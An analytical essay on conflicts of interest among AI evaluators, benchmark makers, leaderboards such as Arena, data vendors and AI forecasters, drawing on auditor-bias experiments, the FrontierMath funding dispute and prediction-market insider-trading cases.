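In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult, invented cases. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it appeared even though no real client or fee was involved. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction that was later overturned, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias".

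In another of the experiments, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that independent experts valued at $14 million. The advisers then gave a private estimate and earned a $3 bonus if it was close to the experts' figure. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers admitted that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

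These private estimates did not differ significantly among advisers offered a fixed fee, a share of the client's gains or the prospect of more business. Taking a side seems to have been enough to bias the estimates, which suggests that fees are not the whole problem. But each combination of role and payment had only about nine advisers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The prospect of more business did change the advisers' public reports. Advisers who hoped for it endorsed their client's valuation without changes only 17 percent of the time, compared with about half in the other groups, and most of the changes they suggested favoured the client even more.

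Bazerman argued in testimony to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that attempts to deter an unconscious bias are "doomed to failure" (published as *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*). If so, raising d or R will do much less than reducing the auditor's reasons to favour the client. His claim is probably too strong, because a $3 bonus is a weak test of deterrence, and a firm that fears a large penalty can pay for a second reviewer or hide the client's name from its graders even if no individual can correct their own bias. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* is also a strong title, given that auditors working for the company in the later experiment still rejected its accounting 71 percent of the time.

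The accounting results may carry over to AI evaluation, which shares some of the conditions that Bazerman and colleagues think make the bias worse. The standards are vague, and the evaluator knows the developer's staff but not the people a dangerous model might eventually hurt. Kalkar and colleagues list how conflicts affect AI evaluators' own judgements as a question that still needs research.

### Where judgement enters an AI evaluation

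Evaluators have the most freedom in elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. They may need to try many prompts, retrain the model slightly, or build "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages. When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. As with red-teaming, weak effort makes a model look safer, and readers can seldom tell when this has happened.

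A stake can also influence when a team stops testing. Suppose each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 2 percent chance of success, independently of the others. A team that stops after 20 attempts has about a two-thirds chance of seeing no successes, compared with less than 2 percent for a team that makes 200. Both teams can report their results truthfully, and a team that wanted to see no successes could find a good reason, such as cost, to stop at 20.

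Before a model can be tested, someone has to turn a broad worry into specific tasks, and a stake can affect which tasks they choose. Asking a model basic biology questions is much easier than finding out whether it could help a novice make a pathogen, but a company can cite either as a test of biological risk. Raji and colleagues note that critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, a maker of hiring software, of focusing on easily measured fairness problems and drawing attention away from harder matters such as privacy and misinformation. Fear of being sued can also narrow the choice of tasks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends legal protection for evaluators partly because those who feel at risk may test less or soften their conclusions.

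A result close to a threshold leaves room for interpretation. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least half of a large class of dangerous tasks, and its model completes 48 out of a random sample of 100. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. An evaluator could truthfully write that the model scored below the threshold, which the developer would much prefer, or that the test can't rule out that the model's true success rate is above it.

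Other AI models now grade many safety tests, and the wording of their instructions can change the score. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one AI judge graded six models under 12 versions of its instructions. It marked between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 as harmful, depending on the version. Most of that range came from rephrasing the instructions without changing their structure or framing. An evaluator who tried all 12 versions and reported one would have the same freedom as a company choosing among rival estimates.

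A stake can also affect when a finding arrives, which is harder to see from the outside. Brundage and colleagues write that developers' own safety teams face pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outside evaluators working to the same launch date may feel some of that pressure, and one who asks for more time could seem difficult to work with. An accurate warning may come too late to stop the launch.

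Evaluators can remove much of this freedom by fixing the tasks, grading instructions, thresholds and stopping rule before the first test. The exception is effort, because a plan can require 40 hours of elicitation but can't ensure that the people doing it try their best to make the model succeed.

### When alarm pays

The same choices can make a model look more dangerous than it is. A team that wants a striking result can keep testing until the safeguards fail, then report the failure without the number of attempts. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators face strong incentives to produce dramatic findings about what models can do. Such findings do well in the media, where a model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves half the time.

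Alarming results can also impress a developer's investors, and Leicht points out that developers can promote such results by featuring them in system cards. A developer might benefit most from findings that its model is alarmingly capable and that its safeguards work. An evaluator who wants to please the developer could overstate the capability and understate the remaining risk in the same report.

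A harsh finding does not prove that an evaluator is independent, because the direction of the financial pressure depends on who is paying and what the evaluator hopes to sell. A vendor looking for new customers gains from a frightening result about models in general, while an assessor that wants to keep one developer as a client gains from a reassuring result about that developer's safeguards.

### When reputation restrains an assessor

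Rating agencies have long told critics that their business depends on accuracy, because nobody would pay for ratings that investors didn't trust. This incentive is strongest when mistakes come to light quickly. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, show in a model that agencies have more reason to be accurate when trading in credit risk is well informed, because the market price then exposes their errors. AI evaluators have no equivalent price, but outsiders can still expose a mistaken verdict on a model's safeguards by breaking them. Concern for reputation should therefore do more to keep safeguard tests honest than to keep estimates of rare disasters honest.

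Bolton and colleagues identify conditions in which reputation fails to stop rating agencies from inflating ratings. Agencies inflate more when many investors take ratings at face value, when the client is large or returns often, and in boom times, when investors are less careful and few investments fail. AI is in a boom now, and its evaluators depend on a handful of very large developers, so by this reasoning it is a poor time to rely on reputation alone.

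Reputation also restrains an assessor less when it has little future business to protect. In a two-period version of the model, the agency always inflates its ratings in the final period. In the period before, it is honest only if its later profits, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, are worth more to it than its current profits. If that chance is 5 percent, the later profits must be worth more than twenty times the current ones. A founder who hopes to sell a testing start-up to an AI developer next year may be close to that final period, and so may an employee about to take a job at a developer.

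Fear for its reputation may not stop even a large firm from slanting its findings. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, recount that before the Enron scandal, US regulators had already found that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, conspired to hide accurate accounts at another client, Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion. They think the pressure to slant conclusions builds so gradually that most professionals in such cases go on believing each decision is justified, rather than weighing the odds and deciding to cheat. Someone who sees nothing wrong in a report has no reason to fear for their reputation when they sign it.

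## What happens when benchmarks and leaderboards depend on the companies they rank?

Benchmarks have fixed tasks and scoring rules, so they leave less room for judgement than most safety tests. But a developer can still gain an advantage by seeing the tasks early, entering many versions of its model, or buying training data from the firm that does the grading. All three practices have caused public disputes since 2024.

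### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished. The leading models solved less than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25 percent. Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

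A month later, a contractor on the project revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that Epoch had made the mathematicians sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email their problems or type them into online editors, but had not actively told them who was paying. In a reply, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and that its promise not to train on them was only a "verbal agreement". He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money.

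Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not, however, stop Epoch from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. The two accounts are consistent if the contract kept only OpenAI's identity and its access to the problems secret. In that case, Epoch could have told all its mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, which was the most important part of the warning, but it told only some of them.

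Epoch's accounts of its safeguard were also confusing. Besiroglu described a held-out set of problems that OpenAI had never seen, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing one. Epoch then explained that it was finalising a set of 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements without the solutions. The economist Paul Romer complained in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the test no longer used problems unknown to OpenAI. A company that has the problem statements can hire mathematicians to solve the problems or write similar ones for training.

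OpenAI was therefore an important client, and Epoch disclosed this late. Whether the relationship distorted a score is a separate question. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10 percent of the problems. Epoch suggests in its notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI may have used better scaffolding, more computing per problem or a different selection of problems (180, against Epoch's 290). The selection alone could hardly explain the gap. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 solved. If nearly all of those problems stayed in the larger set, the same model would have scored about 15 percent there even if it failed every new one.

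A better explanation is that OpenAI released a different model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was smaller and tuned for chat, according to a report in BusinessGhana. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's. Developers' scores aren't always much higher than those outsiders find. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI measured 84.5 percent for GPT-5, compared with the 85.7 percent that OpenAI reported, and found no significant difference for any of the top models it checked. The 25 percent figure came from OpenAI, and Epoch published a much lower one even though OpenAI was its client.

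The held-out problems allow a more direct test of whether OpenAI's access has raised its scores. By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the main set, known as Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, but had not seen the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 percent of the rest. On Tier 4, however, it solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18 percent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 50 percent of the others.

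These results are hard to reconcile with large-scale training on the Tier 4 solutions. The evidence from the main set is weaker. With only 53 solutions held out, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so having the solutions might have raised OpenAI's score by more than 20 points or not at all. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the others. Testing rival companies' models on both groups would help correct for this, because only OpenAI's models should do unusually well on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

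Access can also help a developer that never trains on the problems. The developer can run each experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score, while rivals have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders can't check that statement, and it doesn't cover later models.

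Errors in the benchmark may have mattered more than any favouritism. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, and fixing them gave extra credit only to OpenAI's models. This has an innocent explanation, since GPT-5.2 Pro was then the strongest model on Tier 4, and Epoch had re-run every model that scored above 10 percent on one problem and re-graded old answers on the other. A much larger revision, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, followed in June. It addressed errors in 42 percent of all the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

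Epoch has become far more open about its funding since 2025. FrontierMath's pages now state that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, and that Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have also been clients. The page gives the size of most donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not what the clients paid. xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits, but Epoch had signed no non-disclosure agreement and published the poor result, a Tier 4 score of 2 percent.

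The original dispute now matters less for comparing new models. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems left after the June revision.

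Epoch's newer benchmarks use problems that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions for a sponsor to see. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AIs on 68 such problems and required proofs that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent and the others solved none. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another set, Open Problems, which Epoch alone owns. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers, but OpenAI was the only buyer when the set launched in July 2026. A buyer can privately check as many attempts as it likes, while Epoch runs each model four times per problem.

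### Arena's votes and private tests

Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The resulting ranking has become influential enough that betting markets use it to settle bets.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players. Each AI model i has a strength πᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

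P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Software estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Arena then puts these strengths on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time. The method assumes that the published scores are a fair sample of each model's results. Testing many versions and publishing only the best one breaks that assumption, much like publishing only the lowest of several risk estimates.

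In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers were doing this. They examined about two million votes and the records of 243 models. They also collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 to identify unreleased models. Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories and inferred that Arena had told only some developers that they could test several versions at once.

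Arena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere, which employs many of the paper's authors, test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere ran its private tests on the main leaderboard as part of their research and had never run any before. Arena also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests that its existing rules were unclear on this.

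The two sides disagree most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but summarised the result inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depended on how widely the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena estimates that a developer that tests 50 versions with 3,000 votes gains about 11 points, enough to win 51.6 percent of votes against an otherwise equal model, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

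Arena's estimate covers luck, which new votes correct. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same small model twice and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, which is also why choosing the higher score would be misleading until more votes arrived. In a second experiment, two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap could come from voters really preferring one version, and new votes would not remove that part.

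Arena thinks it is good if private tests help a developer find the version that people prefer. That defence is reasonable when the developer releases that version. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, took second place on the leaderboard. Meta then released a different version for download, which Arena later ranked around 32nd. This is the clearest evidence of a misleading score in the dispute, and it doesn't depend on any simulation. Arena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and Arena changed its own rules.

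Developers also get data from Arena, because visitors' questions pass through their systems. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of this data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. Arena objected that the paper gave open models only 8.8 percent, and said the true figure was 40.9 percent. The 8.8 percent figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the paper's own total to 38.6 percent, so the two sides roughly agree on the facts but disagree about whether the division is fair. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 percent of contests, while the highest share for the small developer Reka was 3.3 percent. Arena says it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them.

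The data can be valuable. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with data from Arena making up zero, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples. On a test of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, the models beat a standard rival 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time, respectively. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught them to answer Arena's kind of question rather than made them more capable overall. Arena replied that the test was judged by an AI and so could not show what human voters would do. The objection limits what the experiment proves about the leaderboard, but Arena's users do repeat questions. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

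The paper also criticises how Arena retires models. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired 80 percent of the proprietary models and 88 to 89 percent of the open ones, a modest difference. Retirement can affect the ranking because visitors' questions change over time. If Arena retires a model before visitors start asking more questions in Russian, for example, the model's old results still count but no longer show how it would do today.

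Arena promised to mark retired models. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the resulting score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes should remove much of the luck from the score, but a developer that tests exactly 10 versions would avoid the label. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every score and a strict public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS with its main figures unchanged, though the abstract no longer named Meta, Google or OpenAI.

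Cohere competes on the leaderboard and would benefit from rules that helped smaller developers. Its researchers acknowledged this interest by listing the models they had submitted. Arena was still a university project during most of the period they studied, so fees can't explain what they found, but it did need the big developers' newest models to attract visitors.

Arena's financial stake has since grown. It became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that May from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, which also owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. In September it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, and by December those sales were running at about $30 million a year. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its investors and commercial service are public knowledge, but to judge the conflict of interest, readers would also need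 to know how much each ranked developer pays. There is no public evidence that Arena has changed a vote or a score for a customer. The evidence of flattering scores concerns private testing, and paying customers now have more leverage to defend that practice.

### Scale AI and other firms that sell training data

Scale AI sold training data to the developers whose models it ranked on its SEAL leaderboards. It wrote private test questions for the leaderboards and hired experts to grade the answers. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a nonvoting 49 percent stake in Scale (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*). Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new "superintelligence" unit but kept a seat on Scale's board.

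Other customers soon pulled back. Google, the largest, reportedly planned to leave, and Microsoft and xAI were looking to reduce their work with Scale, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale, but within days it was winding the work down. Developers were mainly worried that Meta could learn about their unreleased models from the data they ordered, so their departure is weak evidence of whether they trusted the leaderboards.

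The deal changed Scale's conflict of interest. Scale had previously depended on several competing developers, and flattering one would have risked offending the others. Afterwards it had less business from Meta's rivals to lose, and one of the companies it ranked was a very large shareholder. Meta's shares were nonvoting, which limited its formal power, but Wang had a say in Scale's affairs while working for Meta. Anyone who followed the industry would have known about the stake from press coverage, but a reader who saw only a SEAL score in an advertisement might not. No public evidence shows that the deal altered a ranking. If it did, Meta's models should have risen on SEAL after June 2025 relative to their positions on leaderboards in which Meta had no stake.

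A data seller could also favour its customers without meaning to. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) raised this problem seven months before Meta's deal. If the same experts write a developer's training examples and later grade its model, they may prefer answers in the style they taught it. The firm might also use similar questions for training and testing, or choose test questions that suit its customers' strengths.

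Bansal and Maini tested the first idea with two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standing in for two firms' experts. Each answered 10,000 questions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. Both AIs then judged the two copies. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7 percent of the time, while Claude preferred that copy 39.1 percent of the time. On an Arena-style scale, the copy trained on the judge's own answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o judged and by 81 points when Claude judged.

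The choice of judge therefore changed which copy won, even though nobody cheated. But human experts probably differ from one another more than a single AI's repeated answers do, so a real firm's bias could be much smaller. The experiment used no data from Scale and can't show that SEAL favoured anyone. Maini also had a stake, since he worked at DatologyAI, which helps developers choose training data. Bansal and Maini recommend that firms keep training and evaluation apart and disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank. Separate graders would address the problem of shared taste, but the firm's owners would still want to keep their largest customers happy.

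The same concern applies to Mercor and Surge AI, which sell developers training data made by human experts and also publish benchmarks of AI models. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI are more like Arena because they publish rankings and sell evaluation services. Under a useful conflict-of-interest policy, each of these firms would disclose which ranked developers are its customers or investors, what share of its revenue comes from them, and whether a developer can pay for a test and keep a bad result private.

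## Do AI forecasters gain from their own forecasts?

An AI forecast can take years to check, unlike a benchmark score, which describes a model that already exists. The forecaster can make a lot of money in the meantime. Whether that money makes the forecast less honest depends on how the forecaster earns it.

Someone who bets on what she already believes, and can't affect the outcome, loses money if she is wrong. The bet discourages her from exaggerating and shows readers that she means what she says. A well-known forecaster who owns AI shares can profit even if he is wrong, because the shares can rise as soon as people believe him, and he can sell before anyone knows whether he was right. An employee of an AI company, or an outside tester with early access, may know the outcome in advance or be able to change it. Even an accurate bet could give them a reason to do their jobs badly.

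Suppose a contract on a prediction market, where people trade bets on future events, costs 40 cents and pays $1 if AI passes some milestone by the end of 2027. A forecaster who privately puts the chance at 30 percent would expect to lose an average of 10 cents per contract by buying and holding. But if she has enough followers to push the price to 50 cents by announcing a forecast of 70 percent, she can buy before the announcement, sell after it and make 10 cents per contract.

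### How an outside stake breaks a scoring rule

Forecasting tournaments try to reward honesty with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. A common one penalises the squared error. If r is the reported probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the forecaster loses

a(r − x)²

where a sets the size of the penalty. For a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected loss works out as

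a(r − p)² + ap(1 − p)

She can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports r = p.

Now suppose she also gains s × r from outside the tournament, perhaps because a higher forecast raises the price of something she owns. Each extra percentage point earns her the same amount, while the penalty for moving away from p starts close to zero and then grows. Some exaggeration therefore always pays, and her best report (up to a maximum of 1) is

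r = p + s/(2a)

With p = 0.30, a = $100 and s = $20, she maximises her expected payoff by reporting 0.40. Exaggerating by 10 percentage points earns her $2 and adds $1 to her expected penalty. To limit the exaggeration to one percentage point, the organiser would have to raise a to $1,000.

The value of s depends on the forecaster's influence as well as her wealth. If she owns $100,000 of AI shares and each 10-point increase in her forecast raises their price by 0.01 percent, s is $100 and her best report is 0.80. Very few people can move share prices even that much. For everyone else, s is close to zero, so owning shares gives them no reason to lie, although it could still bias them unconsciously.

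Owning shares can also lead a forecaster to understate the chance of fast AI progress. If fast progress would make her rich, an extra dollar may be worth only half as much to her in that case as it would be if progress were slow, so she would rather win a small tournament prize when progress is slow. If she believes the chance of fast progress is 30 percent and her forecast doesn't affect share prices, her best report is about 18 percent.

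A scoring rule can also give someone a reason to make a forecast come true. With a = $100, a person who reported 90 percent loses $1 if the event happens and $81 if it doesn't, so helping to cause the event could save them $80.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that AI would reach roughly human-level general ability by 2027. His website said he had founded an investment firm focused on such AI, and Axios warned readers that he was "not a disinterested party" (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). His hedge fund shares the essay's name, and Fortune (2025) reported that several former OpenAI colleagues saw it as hype repackaged as a pitch to investors.

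The fund grew very large and then nearly collapsed. In July 2026 it lost money on AI stock bets made partly with borrowed money, and it sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel. In a letter on November 24, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). In the same letter, he predicted superintelligence in 2028, backed Anthropic and expected Nvidia to lose value.

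He has an unusually large financial stake in being believed. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, his fund managed more than $10 billion and held an estimated $5 billion of Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's value would therefore be worth about $50 million to the fund. He wrote the letter for existing investors, and the public could read it only because a stock analyst posted it online. But the fund had just lost 65 percent in a quarter, so he needed those investors to stay patient, and Hedgeweek reports that he is considering raising more money in 2027. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund has also said it may move some of its money out of Anthropic, so anyone who buys Anthropic shares because of the letter could be buying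 them from the fund.

The July losses are evidence that Aschenbrenner believes his forecasts, since he risked the fund on them. The evidence would be stronger if he had bet only his own money, because hedge fund managers usually take a share of the profits while their investors bear most of the losses.

Aschenbrenner's record so far doesn't show an obvious bias toward his holdings. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the chipmaker AMD later reaffirmed a forecast for the AI chip market that Aschenbrenner had cited, and then announced a much larger one. But Aschenbrenner expected the US government to nationalise the AI laboratories. Instead, it allowed exports of advanced chips for data centres in the Gulf, which he had argued against. Nationalisation would probably have hurt private shareholders, so it is hard to blame that mistake on his investments.

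Official filings are a poor guide to what an investor like this stands to gain. The fund's reported holdings fell from $20.24 billion at the end of June to $1.58 billion at the end of September (Beren 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*). These filings leave out cash, private stakes and bets that a share will fall, and they count an option at the full value of the shares it covers. Anthropic was still private in September, so the filing omitted the fund's stake in it, which was probably worth about three times everything the filing listed.

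### AI 2027 and the stake in an earlier forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI let former staff keep their shares, so he may still have owned some when *AI 2027* came out.

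His refusal is much better evidence of independence than an ordinary disclosure form. Readers can't tell from it what he or his co-authors own now, but a line beside each new forecast could list their holdings. It is also unclear how owning shares would bias him. Investors who believed superintelligence was close might pay more for AI companies. But AI kills everyone in one of the scenario's two endings, and readers who took that seriously might demand regulation that lowered the companies' value.

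The authors have a clearer stake in their reputation. The project depends on donations, and its best-known work has a year in the title. A forecaster with that stake may be slow to change a date, or may interpret a vague word like "superintelligence" generously when the date arrives. However, Kokotajlo's central estimate was already 2028 when the scenario appeared, and later in 2025 he said it had moved to around 2030. People who have spent years predicting that AI progress will stall have the opposite stake, and they too can protect their record by changing what counts as progress.

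Forecasters can also start companies whose prospects depend on what they forecast. In April 2025 three people who had worked at Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. That same month two of the founders, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, argued in a podcast interview that human-level AI was still about thirty years away. If their stake in the company influenced them, it didn't do so in the obvious direction, since investors would presumably like to hear that automation is close.

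### Bets on the best model

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, has run monthly markets on which company has the best AI model and settled them using scores from Arena's leaderboard. The prices are therefore forecasts of leaderboard position, and any distortion in the ranking also affects the payouts.

Some people know far more than the price reflects. A developer's staff know when they plan to release a model, and private tests on Arena may have shown them how well it performs. If a contract on their company costs 40 cents and they know the company has a 90 percent chance of winning, they can expect to make 50 cents per contract. Arena's own staff can see new votes coming in, and they decide when a new model joins the ranking. Ordinary traders can also vote on Arena for a model whose style they recognise. One person's votes usually matter little, but the top models are sometimes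 only a few points apart, so a small change in score can decide which traders get paid.

### Trading on inside knowledge

In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Two months later Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which excerpts that report, calls this the first confirmed case of its kind at a large technology company. OpenAI hasn't said who the employee was or what they traded.

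The practice may be more common than one dismissal suggests. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on events involving OpenAI, held in 60 accounts and dating back to March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. This is suspicious, but the evidence would be stronger with a count of the new accounts that made similar bets and lost. Some of the winners may have been following rumours or copying other traders.

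Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had earlier defended informed betting because it gives people a financial reason to reveal what they know, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. He has a point about accuracy, because a price that includes inside knowledge is usually a better forecast. But the insider's profit comes from traders who didn't know, and a bet can change how the insider behaves. Suppose an outside tester pays $4,000 for 10,000 contracts that each pay $1 if a model's release slips past the end of the month. Asking for another week of tests could then be worth $10,000 to the tester, even if the model is ready.

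The platforms have since become stricter. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, banned two people it accused of insider trading, neither of them from an AI company. Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the US Justice Department, according to *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026).

The largest known case at a frontier AI developer involved search trends rather than AI models. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with using confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported. He allegedly looked up the most popular searches of 2025 with an internal tool and bet on which celebrities would make Google's annual list. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts in the United States, also sued him, seeking a trading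 ban and other penalties. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

The law firm Debevoise called this the first such case against an employee of a public company. In *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), it advised companies to check whether their personal trading rules cover prediction markets. The same advice applies to evaluators, whose staff may learn a model's abilities and release date weeks before the public does. There may already be a comparable case in auditing, where an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026).

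### What forecasting bodies can require

Coefficient Giving treats bets on prediction markets as personal investments, like individual stocks, and its staff may not trade on important non-public information. Its list of restricted companies might not stop someone from betting on which company will top a leaderboard, because such a bet isn't a trade in the company's shares. The ban on using non-public information would apply only if the person had some. An evaluator could close this gap by forbidding its staff to bet on any model or company it tests.

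Epoch AI has another reason for such a rule, because its own benchmarks can be used to check whether its forecasts were right. It also invests in AI stocks, so the organisation has a stake even if none of its staff do.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and experienced forecasters, and the website Metaculus collects forecasts from the public, so both mostly publish other people's predictions. If they barred participants from owning AI shares, they would lose many of the best-informed ones. They could instead ask participants for their employer and the rough size of their AI holdings, then publish the average forecast for each group. Readers could then see whether shareholders expected faster progress, without anyone having to reveal their finances by name.

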